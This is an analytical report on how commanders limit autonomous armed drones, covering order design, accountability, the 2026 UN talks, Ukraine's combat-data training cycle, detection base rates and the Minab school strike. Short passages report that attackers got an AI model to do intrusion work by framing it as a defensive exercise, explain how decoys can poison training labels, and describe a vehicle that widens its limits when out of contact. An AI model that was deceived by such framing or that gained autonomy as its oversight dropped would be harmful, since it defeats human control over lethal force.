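Suppose a commander wants to keep ammunition from reaching enemy guns for one night and has six armed drones. The supply road runs south through a valley, over a bridge and past a village with a clinic. A workable order has at least seven parts:

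| Part of the order | What the staff enter |
|---|---|
| Task | Stop ammunition travelling south |
| Area | A box 12 km long and 5 km wide |
| Time | 22:00 to 04:00 |
| Permitted targets | Two models of military cargo truck, moving south |
| Autonomy in each phase | Search and tracking: on the loop. Attack on the open road: on the loop, after a 40-second warning. Attack within 500 m of the village: in the loop |
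| When to ask a person | Classification score below 0.95; people visible within 100 m of the truck |
| When to stop | Link lost for 60 seconds; position uncertain by more than 50 m; time expired; recall ordered |

The drones can check every entry except the task. Cameras cannot see ammunition inside a closed truck, so the staff have substituted a visible sign, two models of truck moving south, which will be right on most nights.

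The order must list the conditions for asking permission separately from the conditions for stopping, because asking depends on the radio. It must also state what the drone does if it requests permission and gets no reply. In this order, the drone holds its fire. The drone must be able to apply the conditions for stopping using only its onboard systems.

Devitt points out that when a sensor reports 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck, the figure describes how well the picture fits the software's model, which may not fit the world. An enemy can fool the sensor with cardboard cut-outs, and in fog the sensor may classify every vehicle as a truck. A commander who sets a threshold of 95% therefore can't assume that 19 attacks in 20 will hit the right target.

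The list of permitted targets matters most for civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons should be limited to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, and can stop being lawful targets before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The order for the valley stays within the ICRC's limit because it permits only army trucks.

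### The trucks from the flooded village

At 01:30 a dam gives way upstream. Enemy soldiers load the people of a flooded village into army cargo trucks and drive them south along the open road. The trucks match the expected model, place and time, and the software scores them at 0.98. Canvas covers hide the passengers, so the drones detect no people nearby. The drones signal that they will attack unless the supervisor objects within 40 seconds.

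The drones are following the order exactly, and the ICRC's restriction would not protect the passengers, because the trucks are still army trucks. A lieutenant watching the same road might notice that the convoy came from the flood, remember that the order was meant to stop ammunition, and hold fire. The commander can add "ask if there is a flood" to the next order, but the next unforeseen situation will probably be different.

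Researchers have proposed several ways of writing better orders, and the trucks are a fair test of them.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people delegate work to automation, modeled their "Playbook" on team sports, where a captain calls a play by name and the players already know most of what it involves. A supervisor using Playbook can call "watch the road" and let the software work out the routes, or change one detail of the play and keep the rest.

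In experiments published in 2005, people played capture-the-flag with simulated robots. They did best when they could combine ready-made plays with direct steering, although their workload rose slightly. In another comparison, the more flexible interfaces helped people in charge of four robots but not those in charge of eight.

Navies already use something similar. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), notes that the commander of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system chooses among prepared "doctrines", which mix levels of autonomy for different threats. The system then acts within the chosen doctrine, without the commander approving every interception.

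Plays let a commander give and change orders quickly. One call of "hold and watch" can stop all six drones, but only if the supervisor hears about the flood and the call gets through. A library of plays covers only the situations its designers thought of, which tempts a hurried commander to call the nearest match. A game with no civilians in it can't show how often that would be the wrong call.

### Signing a directive

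A play can be short because somebody worked out its contents earlier. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for doing this work properly. It would resemble the document in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Beforehand, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down fast engagements until people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as long undersea surveillance, so that attention didn't wander.

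The commander would then sign a document covering the authorised missions, the terrain and weather the machine can handle, the commander's goals, how much risk the commander will accept, and the records the machine must keep. The document would also set out which responsibilities belong to the manufacturer and which to the commander. Drawing on medical consent, Devitt adds that a commander who signs on partial or misleading information has not made a free decision and cannot bear full responsibility for it.

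This gives commanders time to deliberate and leaves evidence that they did. But Devitt acknowledges that, in medicine, a wealth of evidence suggests advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't foresee the choices they will face. Devitt hopes for better results with machines, since engineers can restrict what a machine does and it won't later revise the agreement.

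That reply supports both sides of the argument. A doctor who sees that a directive doesn't fit the case can ask what the patient would have wanted, whereas the drones over the valley will keep following their instructions. Detailed instructions have failed human soldiers too. Devitt cites the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

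Medical directives also get much of their moral force from patients deciding about their own bodies. A commander's directive can show that the commander took care, but the people in the trucks never consented to it.

### Drawing a map

Carey concludes that approval of each strike cannot be the main safeguard, because jamming has severed radio links in the war in Ukraine. He thinks a program prepared before the flight isn't enough either. In one flight a drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and no single program suits all three. Setting the program for the most delicate of them loses most of the benefit of autonomy, and changing it in flight requires the radio link that jamming cuts.

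He proposes setting the limits by location. Staff would divide the area into cells, classify the risk in each, and give each cell a ceiling on autonomy for a fixed period. Testers would separately certify how far each type of drone can be trusted with each kind of task. A suitably certified drone could attack by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other drone would need direct human control.

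The drone carries the map and changes mode when it crosses a boundary or when its clock reaches a set time, so no one has to send it a message. Without satellite signals, its estimate of its position drifts, but engineers can measure the drift and bar the drone from cells that require more precision. When a period expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode.

Armies already use time-limited "kill boxes" and no-fire areas, so the idea would be familiar to them. It also helps investigators, who can see who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expires. After a bad strike, they can check whether the staff classified the cell correctly and whether the drone had met the requirements for its certificate.

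The map becomes inaccurate when people move. The open road was empty of civilians at 22:00, but the staff's classification ran until 04:00. Shorter periods would help but would take more staff time. If the staff divided the valley into 60 cells of one square kilometre and renewed each one every hour, they would make 360 classifications in the night. At two minutes each, that is 12 hours of work in a six-hour patrol, and the drones would still need a link to receive the changes.

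Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people make the final designation. But he complains that approving strikes often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature", and the same could happen to a commander who signs 60 machine-drafted cells an hour. Carey answers that staff can choose cells large enough to review properly, but large cells are more likely to contain both an empty road and a village.

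### Turning intent into numbers

Plays, directives and maps mostly restrict what a machine may do. Annett and Giordano also want the commander's intent to shape which options the software produces. Their Synthesized Command & Control (SYNTHComm) would replace occasional human decisions with constraints and weights that are derived from that intent and apply continuously.

In one model, the software's behaviour is a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly a kind of behaviour changes. Low frequencies cover slow-changing things such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, while high frequencies cover quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down like a slider on a sound mixer, and S(f) is the resulting behaviour. If the weights are plain multipliers, then S(f) = W(f) × A(f), so a weight of 0 removes a reaction and a weight of 0.5 halves its influence.

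This could help with planning software that produces hundreds of options nobody has time to read, as in the Air Force's 2025 trials. Intent would at least influence the list before it reached an officer. But the proposal is far from a working design. Annett and Giordano don't explain how a staff would turn a sentence of intent into W(f), and they report no trial. In the text they define S(f) as the system's actual behaviour, but in their diagram they label it "supervisory constraints". A weight of 0.5 makes sense for a choice of speed or route but is harder to interpret for an attack, which either happens or doesn't.

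Weights also obscure moral choices by turning them into arithmetic. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested that commanders assign weights to a law-of-war checklist, so that responsibility falls on "the commander who set the weights". Suppose the software adds 10 points for each truck destroyed, subtracts 4 for each bystander likely to die, and approves any strike that scores above zero. It will accept up to two likely bystander deaths to destroy one truck, and up to twelve to destroy five.

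The law lets commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but it forbids aiming at civilians whatever the advantage, so that ban has to be a fixed constraint rather than a weight. Neither a constraint nor a weight would have spared the people under the canvas, because the software didn't detect them.

### Delegating a purpose

Of the five designs, only the more ambitious form of "meaningful human command" tries to give the machine the reason for the order, which the lieutenant had. Devitt used the phrase to mean command through directives. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses it for something closer to mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but leave the method to them.

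In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the track slows the vehicle and adds 2–3%, so it carries on. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

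It seems right for an ambulance blocked by a tree to loosen its limits when it can't reach anyone, since waiting could kill the patient. The same rule would be alarming in an armed drone, because the drone would gain freedom just as it lost supervision, and an enemy could cause this by jamming its communications.

One way to keep the benefit would be to let the machine use the commander's purpose as a reason to hold fire, but never as a reason to attack something outside the list. The drones over the valley could then hold fire on a convoy from a flooded village because it probably isn't carrying ammunition. The drawback is that they would sometimes let real ammunition through.

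It is unclear whether machines can interpret a purpose reliably enough. Robert Bunker earlier answered "yes and no" to whether they could handle shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They rely partly on recent advances in AI and partly on the vehicle's success in their own fictional story, which doesn't show that a real vehicle would succeed. They accept that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, but think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough.

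### Why the commander still answers for the patrol

Whichever design an army chooses, somebody has to answer for the result. The usual argument for holding the commander responsible is that commanders already answer for soldiers they cannot see and shells they cannot call back. By the same reasoning, if it is lawful to fire a shell after checking the target area, it should also be lawful to launch a drone after setting limits on where and when it operates and what it can attack. Carey reasons that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon, and that the commander and the state keep their duties to spare civilians.

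Comparing drones to soldiers works less well than comparing them to shells. Command responsibility, in its usual legal sense, makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone cannot commit a crime or stand trial, so lawyers have to look at the commander's own decision to use it, as they would with artillery. But a shell lands within a known distance of its aiming point, while a drone picks its target from whatever it encounters. The comparison with shells therefore holds only to the extent that the commander's order makes the drone's effects similarly predictable.

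Holding commanders responsible for limits they set in advance is hardest when a system behaves in ways they could not have foreseen. Devitt accepts the common philosophical view that people aren't morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp reach a similar conclusion about legal responsibility in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, where they compare some features of a weapon's design to unexpected weather, which is outside the commander's control. Taken alone, this reasoning would reward ignorance, because commanders would have less to answer for if they understood less about their drones.

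Commanders should be judged on their decision to launch. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike. A commander may not know which army truck the drones will hit, and good limits can make this tolerable. But a commander who doesn't know whether the drones will hit only army trucks should not launch them, and can fairly be held responsible for doing so.

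Blame in the valley case depends largely on what the staff knew. If they received a report at midnight that the dam was failing and left the order running, they and their commander are to blame. If nobody could have known, the strike may be a tragedy for which no one is to blame, as when a shell hits a building with a family hidden in the cellar. Responsibility may also lie with whoever certified the software or misclassified the road.

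Holding only the person who signed responsible would let everyone else avoid blame. Devitt borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a complex system they did not really control. A commander with no say in the testing, the map or the hour of launch could end up in that position.

### Actions that finish before anyone can object

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, makes a sharper objection to on-the-loop control. He argues that if a machine acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can step in, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision he or she never made.

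This objection is too strong for an action that the order clearly covers. A commander who authorised attacks on army trucks along the open road did decide on them, hours earlier. But the objection is right about everything the commander left to the supervisor's veto. If the 40-second warning was supposed to catch mistakes and nobody can use it, the patrol has lost a safeguard the commander was counting on. A prudent commander writes the order as if no one will be watching and treats the veto as an extra safeguard.

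Oktenli adds that checking actions one at a time can miss the harm they do together. Six drones could each hit a permitted truck near the bridge and together block the only road out of the flood. A limit on the total, such as two attacks near the bridge before the drones must ask again, would catch this if the drones share a count.

Oktenli also worries that an enemy may trick an AI into exceeding its limits. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that state-linked attackers had got its model to do most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli would therefore put the final check outside the AI, ideally in hardware that the AI doesn't control. On the drones, this could be a simple circuit that blocks weapon release outside the box or after 04:00, regardless of the software's output.

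For grave and irreversible actions, Oktenli wants the machine to pause for a set time and abort unless it receives authorisation. That would have saved the villagers if the supervisor had known about the flood or had been busy. But it also puts a person back in the loop, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop every strike. This default is better suited to attacks that can wait than to a ship's defence against incoming missiles.

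### A way back into control, or none at all

Jensen and Sharp want every lethal autonomous weapon to have a "reentry" path that lets a person take over. They expect states to use such weapons with people out of the loop and think this will probably be lawful, but they want the path because even good software will fail in unusual situations. They cite a Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming missile strike although his computers rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, and his doubt may have prevented a nuclear war.

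They also argue that commanders who cannot at least turn a weapon off cannot be held responsible when it goes astray. Artillery seems to be an exception, since nobody can turn off a shell in flight and gunners still answer for where they aimed it. The argument is more persuasive for a six-hour patrol, because a great deal can change in that time. It seems unfair to blame a commander at 04:00 for failing to act on news that arrived at 01:45 if the designers had left no way to act on it.

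The power to intervene is useful only if supervisors use it, and Jensen and Sharp expect them to distrust their own judgment when it differs from the machine's. They still want states to punish wrongful interventions, while excusing any that were justified by the circumstances, whatever the result. That standard is fair in principle, but a supervisor who could face an inquiry for stopping the drones, and none for letting them proceed, has a strong reason not to intervene. To offset this, failing to intervene would have to carry the same risk of an inquiry.

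Wood (2026) argues that users can control a weapon even if they cannot intervene after activating it. He defends out-of-the-loop weapons, which he calls "off-the-loop", and thinks some versions of the demand for "meaningful human control" are disguised bans because they rule out any fully autonomous use. In his view, limits set beforehand can make a weapon an extension of the user's will, so that the user keeps both control and responsibility.

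Wood gives the example of a smart thermostat that adjusts an office to suit its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater and has invited a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat lowers the temperature. Suppose the owner could change the setting only early in the morning and forgot about the visitor. Wood concludes that the owner controlled the thermostat throughout and that the moral failure was the owner's.

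This is a good answer to the claim that responsibility requires an off switch. It helps less in deciding which weapons are acceptable, because a thermostat can do only a few things, its owner knows roughly what they are, and most of them are easy to undo. Wood's case is strongest where an order can limit a weapon almost as much, for example against warships in a stretch of sea that other ships have left. In the valley, with its village and its one road, the staff would be relying on knowing at 22:00 everything that would matter until 04:00. Wood also assumes that the states using these weapons are trying to obey the law.

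### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have been arguing over much the same questions in Geneva since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus after three years of work. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements a "monumental result". The elements describe what counts as such a weapon, require human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and cover risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. They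 leave open whether any instrument will be binding.

The ICRC had examined the July draft in detail. It wanted to keep a ban on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, a standard close to the test for launching the drones over the valley. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, which earlier drafts had contained. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another revised draft dated September 3, the day before adoption. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

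Governments already read the agreed words differently. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that control and human judgment should not mean constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms of control. On either reading, an order with well-chosen limits could meet the requirement without anyone approving individual strikes. Austria holds that people must always remain in control of these weapons. Whether that rules out such an order depends on what "control" means.

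The review conference began on November 16 and ended before dawn on the 21st. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to win consensus. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

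The conference did agree on a two-year mandate. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

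The mandate goes further than earlier agreements to keep talking because it requires the group to produce a text. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028. Until then, the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and each government decides how tightly its commanders must limit the area, the hours and the list of targets.

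## How combat experience is stored and used again

In its 2009 plan for drones, the United States Air Force expected that people at networked support sites could program new tactics into future swarms at any time, or that the drones could learn from the experience of others in the swarm. Either way, a lesson from one fight would reach every drone.

Captured knowledge is combat experience or expertise that people have recorded in a form machines can use again. On-the-loop control depends heavily on it, because a machine that doesn't wait for approval needs stored knowledge to replace what an operator would otherwise contribute at the moment of attack. Drones patrolling a valley road, for instance, need software that can tell an army truck from a dairy lorry, and a map that shows the nearby village in the right place.

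Programmers can test a tactic in simulation and withdraw it if it fails. But when drones learn from one another during a fight, a mistake can spread as fast as a good idea, possibly before any person knows about it. Drones that share what they learn are therefore probably more likely than a group of lieutenants to all make the same error.

### Rules, records, footage and models

Written rules are the oldest form of captured knowledge. A staff might write that trucks driving south without lights after midnight probably carry ammunition. Any officer can read that rule, dispute it and delete it, but it covers only the cases its author thought of.

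A target template describes how a target appears to a sensor, including features such as a truck's length and the hot patch over its engine. The Air Force planners wrote in 2009 that target-recognition software usually compared sensor readings with these templates, and that the comparison became slower and more complicated as types of target multiplied and surroundings varied. A muddy truck half hidden by a tree, for example, matches its template poorly.

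Intelligence records describe particular places, units or objects. According to Defense One (2026), when an American commander asks for options, an intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Other staff match the targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan and then into orders for units. A wrong entry made early in this process can therefore reach everyone who works on the plan.

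Labelled footage is video or still images in which people have marked what each object is. Developers use it to train a model, a program whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until its answers match the labels. A trained model may recognise a muddy truck behind a tree even though nobody described what such a truck looks like. An analyst can correct a record by changing one entry, but a model has no separate entry for trucks, so developers usually have to collect better examples, train it again and make sure the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

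Armed forces have long recorded far more than they could use. Air Force planners complained that most drone video "falls on the floor" after its live use, with nobody analysing it for what else it could reveal about the enemy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The Pentagon's main tool for dealing with this backlog is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes.

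### Ukraine's cycle of recording and training

Ukraine has gone furthest in turning recordings of a current war into training material. People record combat, label the recordings, train a model on them, test and field the model, and then record again.

Combat data is easier to record than to reuse. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air collecting many terabytes of footage daily. Ukraine also gathers data from microphones and electronic warfare. The footage over-represents whatever crews chose to look at, so a stretch of front under constant attack will fill far more of the archive than a quiet town behind it.

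Labelling takes much more work. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by the name Walrus, told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data, together with training, is always the slowest and most expensive part of building a good model. At 30 seconds an image, a million images would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Labelling mistakes also carry over into the model. If labellers mark burnt-out tanks simply as "tank", the model will learn to direct drones at wrecks.

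Walrus considers data and label quality far more important than model quality. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, puts more weight on volume and says his company trained its AI on "millions" of videos. He also credits consistently high-quality training, so they partly agree.

Units keep their material in separate databases, so someone also has to bring it together. For this, Ukraine built the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment in which companies can train and check their models. Two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir developed it jointly. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes the Dataroom's collections of ordinary and thermal images of flying targets, taken with different sensors, in varied weather and at different times of day. A second platform,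 Avengers Labs, offers Ukrainian and foreign companies millions of labelled frames from combat flights, including images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and attack drones.

Companies then train a separate model for each task. Jack, another National Guard developer, explained that spotting a distant Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses, is a different problem from following a small quadcopter at 200 metres. Tracking by heat at night is different again from tracking in daylight.

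Developers test a model on labelled footage they kept out of training. They can easily inflate its score by accident if they split neighbouring frames of a video between training and testing. The frames are nearly identical, so the model is tested on the same truck it was trained on. Footage from flights in a later month and over another part of the front makes a fairer test.

After testing, the armed forces load the model onto drones or into Delta, Ukraine's battle-management network, and the next flights produce new footage. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, sees this constant updating as Ukraine's real advantage over countries that train on satellite pictures and mock-up targets. But the cycle doesn't correct all its errors. When a model misses a hidden gun, the footage looks like an empty field and will be archived as one unless a person checks it.

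In March 2026, Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, on the "millions of annotated images" his country had collected on tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners can train models on the platform without receiving the sensitive data itself. This precaution makes sense, since Walrus warned that the footage can reveal where units operate and how they choose targets. But withholding the data may make it harder for a foreign company to find out why its model keeps making the same mistake.

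Britain signed an AI partnership agreement on 24 August that gives it access to the Avengers Labs database. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that the first two projects involve the companies Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One will combine Ukrainian data with British technology to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the other will develop low-power AI chips for uncrewed systems. A defence source said Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Pictures of Russian tanks would be useful to any army that expects to face them, but a model trained mostly on pictures from Ukrainian fields would need testing before anyone relied on it in different terrain, such as a Norwegian forest.

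### What the recordings leave out

Footage records what people did much better than why they did it. Suppose a pilot follows a truck for two minutes and then turns away. The pilot may have noticed a child in the cab, or the battery may have been low. In either case, the archive shows a truck that nobody attacked. A model trained on many such recordings could learn to copy a pilot's usual choices without learning what would have changed the pilot's mind. It would help if crews recorded their reasons after each flight, though tired people tend to write short explanations and may forget some of what influenced them.

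Another problem is that a model can score well without learning to recognise rare events. If civilians ride in army trucks in one of every 10,000 sightings, a model that never recognises them can still be right 99.99% of the time about whether they are present. A million sightings would include only about 100 examples, and several might come from the same convoy. Developers can add simulated cases or give rare ones more weight in training, but they have to think of the case first, and nobody planning the valley patrol thought of a flooded village.

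Some skill is also hard to put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An experienced analyst may feel that a depot looks wrong before realising that it has no tyre tracks. Trained models have an advantage over written rules here because they can learn from examples the patterns that no expert could describe, but only if the clue is in the recording. If a pilot is suspicious because of what the infantry said on the radio that morning, the video will not show the reason.

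Armed forces also lose this kind of skill through ordinary personnel policy. The Air Force planners noted that most people in drone operations, intelligence and link support served only one tour with drones, which limited their experience to three years. They wanted proper careers in the field so that expertise could build up. Stored data can make up for some of the loss when people leave, but someone still has to know enough to notice when the data is wrong.

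### Why 90% detection can mean 49% accuracy

Ukraine's figures mostly measure volume. The main published result concerns an automated detection system trained on Avengers Labs data, which processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. According to the Ukrainian ministry figures that Rozouvan reports, the system detects 70% of all targets in real time. This is useful because people could never watch so much video. The 70% figure doesn't include false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the system is right when it reports a target. It also depends on how the ministry counted the targets that the system missed.

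Suppose a drone passes 1,000 objects in a day. Fifty are targets, and the other 950 are objects such as farm vehicles, wrecks and sheds. In tests, the software detected 90% of targets and gave false alarms on 5% of everything else. Then snow falls, the enemy paints its trucks white, and the detection rate drops to 60% while the false alarm rate rises to 10%.

| | Conditions like the tests | Changed conditions |
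|---|---|---|
| Targets detected, of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Total alerts | 92.5 | 125 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 24% |

Even in good conditions, about half the alerts are wrong, averaged over many days, because harmless objects outnumber targets nineteen to one. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

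The accuracy of alerts can depend as much on the mix of objects as on the software. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would make 95% of alerts right. A test with equal numbers of tanks and tractors will therefore overstate how accurate the alerts will be on a road full of tractors. In the original mix of 50 targets and 950 other objects, Ukraine's 70% detection rate would make 79% of alerts right if the false-alarm rate were 1%, but only 27% if it were 10%.

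Because of the snow, a person in the loop has to refuse three alerts out of four, which is tiring but may prevent wrong strikes. An on-the-loop drone that attacks whenever nobody objects would start 95 wrong attacks for every 30 right ones. Its supervisor sees neither rate directly, only a rise in alerts from about 92 to 125 a day, which could easily be mistaken for a busy day at the front.

The software's confidence scores may not give any warning either. Air Force Times describes an Air Force targeting AI that was about 25% accurate in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm. This is a single case from an older system, but it is evidence that a model can fail badly in new conditions and still produce high confidence scores.

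Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a company in its Brave1 programme can automate 95% of the process of intercepting a drone. This is the share of the work that is automated rather than a success rate, and the remaining 5% could include the decision to attack. The ministry also says that new interceptors are already finding and destroying Shaheds autonomously. This is a practical result of the training cycle, but it is hard to judge how good without the number of failed attempts. Shaheds are also a favourable case for autonomous interception, because a drone against the sky is easier to distinguish than a truck on a village road and carries no people.

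Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of the terrain, doubts that data is very useful without good engineers and a clear problem to solve. Several developers told Euromaidan Press much the same. To measure what the data contributes, Ukraine would have to compare similar units using models trained with and without it, which would be difficult for an army under attack.

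### Camouflage, deception and weapons that keep learning

An enemy can choose when and how to change its appearance. In 2009, Air Force planners expected opponents to find ways to counter target recognition, and they concluded that autonomous targeting systems would have to be able to learn. Netting or a false roof can hide a truck, and a plywood decoy can draw attacks away from real trucks. Developers can use new footage to train the model on both, but they have to train it again when the enemy changes the netting.

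Deception can also affect the stored data. Suppose an enemy puts white tape on cheap decoys and lets drones find them. Analysts label the taped vehicles in the footage as worthless. The labels are correct, but the next model learns from them to ignore any vehicle with white tape, and the enemy then tapes its real trucks. A careful analyst with time to look might ask why anyone would bother to tape a decoy.

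This trick would be much more dangerous against a weapon that updates itself. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security News Wire), Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data before use, from continual-learning systems, which keep updating themselves from new data after deployment. Most AI systems are static. A continual-learning drone could absorb the false lesson in one afternoon. With a static drone, the enemy would have to wait for the next version, and people would have a chance to notice the tape before then.

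Certification becomes harder for the same reason. Testers certify a static weapon by measuring its errors under known conditions and deciding whether it is good enough. If the weapon then changes its own model, the certificate describes a version that no longer exists. Testers cannot test every possible later version, because the changes depend on what the weapon encounters and on what the enemy shows it. Areej adds that it would be hard to assign responsibility after a bad strike, since the commander, the operator, the developers and the certifying authority could each blame the change.

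The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 deals with part of this by requiring new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. The natural way to comply is to keep the model fixed during a mission, bring its recordings home, and release the improved model as a new version after testing. If testing takes three weeks and the enemy changes its camouflage every two, however, each version will be out of date when it arrives. An army under that pressure will be tempted to shorten the tests. It would be safer to let unarmed reconnaissance drones learn quickly and limit armed ones to tested versions, since a reconnaissance drone's mistakes are easier to undo.

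Areej says the recent autonomous attacks in Ukraine did not involve weapons that adapted to battlefield data, so the danger is still mostly in the future. Areej would limit where and when adaptive weapons may operate, monitor them continuously, and keep a reliable way to switch them off. These safeguards matter even more for adaptive weapons than for static ones, because a commander cannot rely on earlier tests of a weapon that may have changed since.

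### An old entry for a school in Minab

Stored knowledge can also become wrong because nobody updates it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

School was in session that morning when news arrived that bombs were falling on Tehran, and staff began phoning parents to collect their children. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes a father who picked up his son and offered two young relatives a lift. They told him their own father was coming, and ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, found that many parents had half an hour's notice or less. A teacher who survived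 said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's September investigation, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

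According to Bloomberg's earlier reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Commanders never received the remark. Over the following years, people reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. An American official gave the Associated Press a more specific account, saying the analyst had identified the building as a school. If that is right, the armed forces had the correct identification in one of their own systems for about seven years.

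The database made such failures likely. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases were never connected to it. Some target data used during operations in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so Minab was an extreme case of a known problem.

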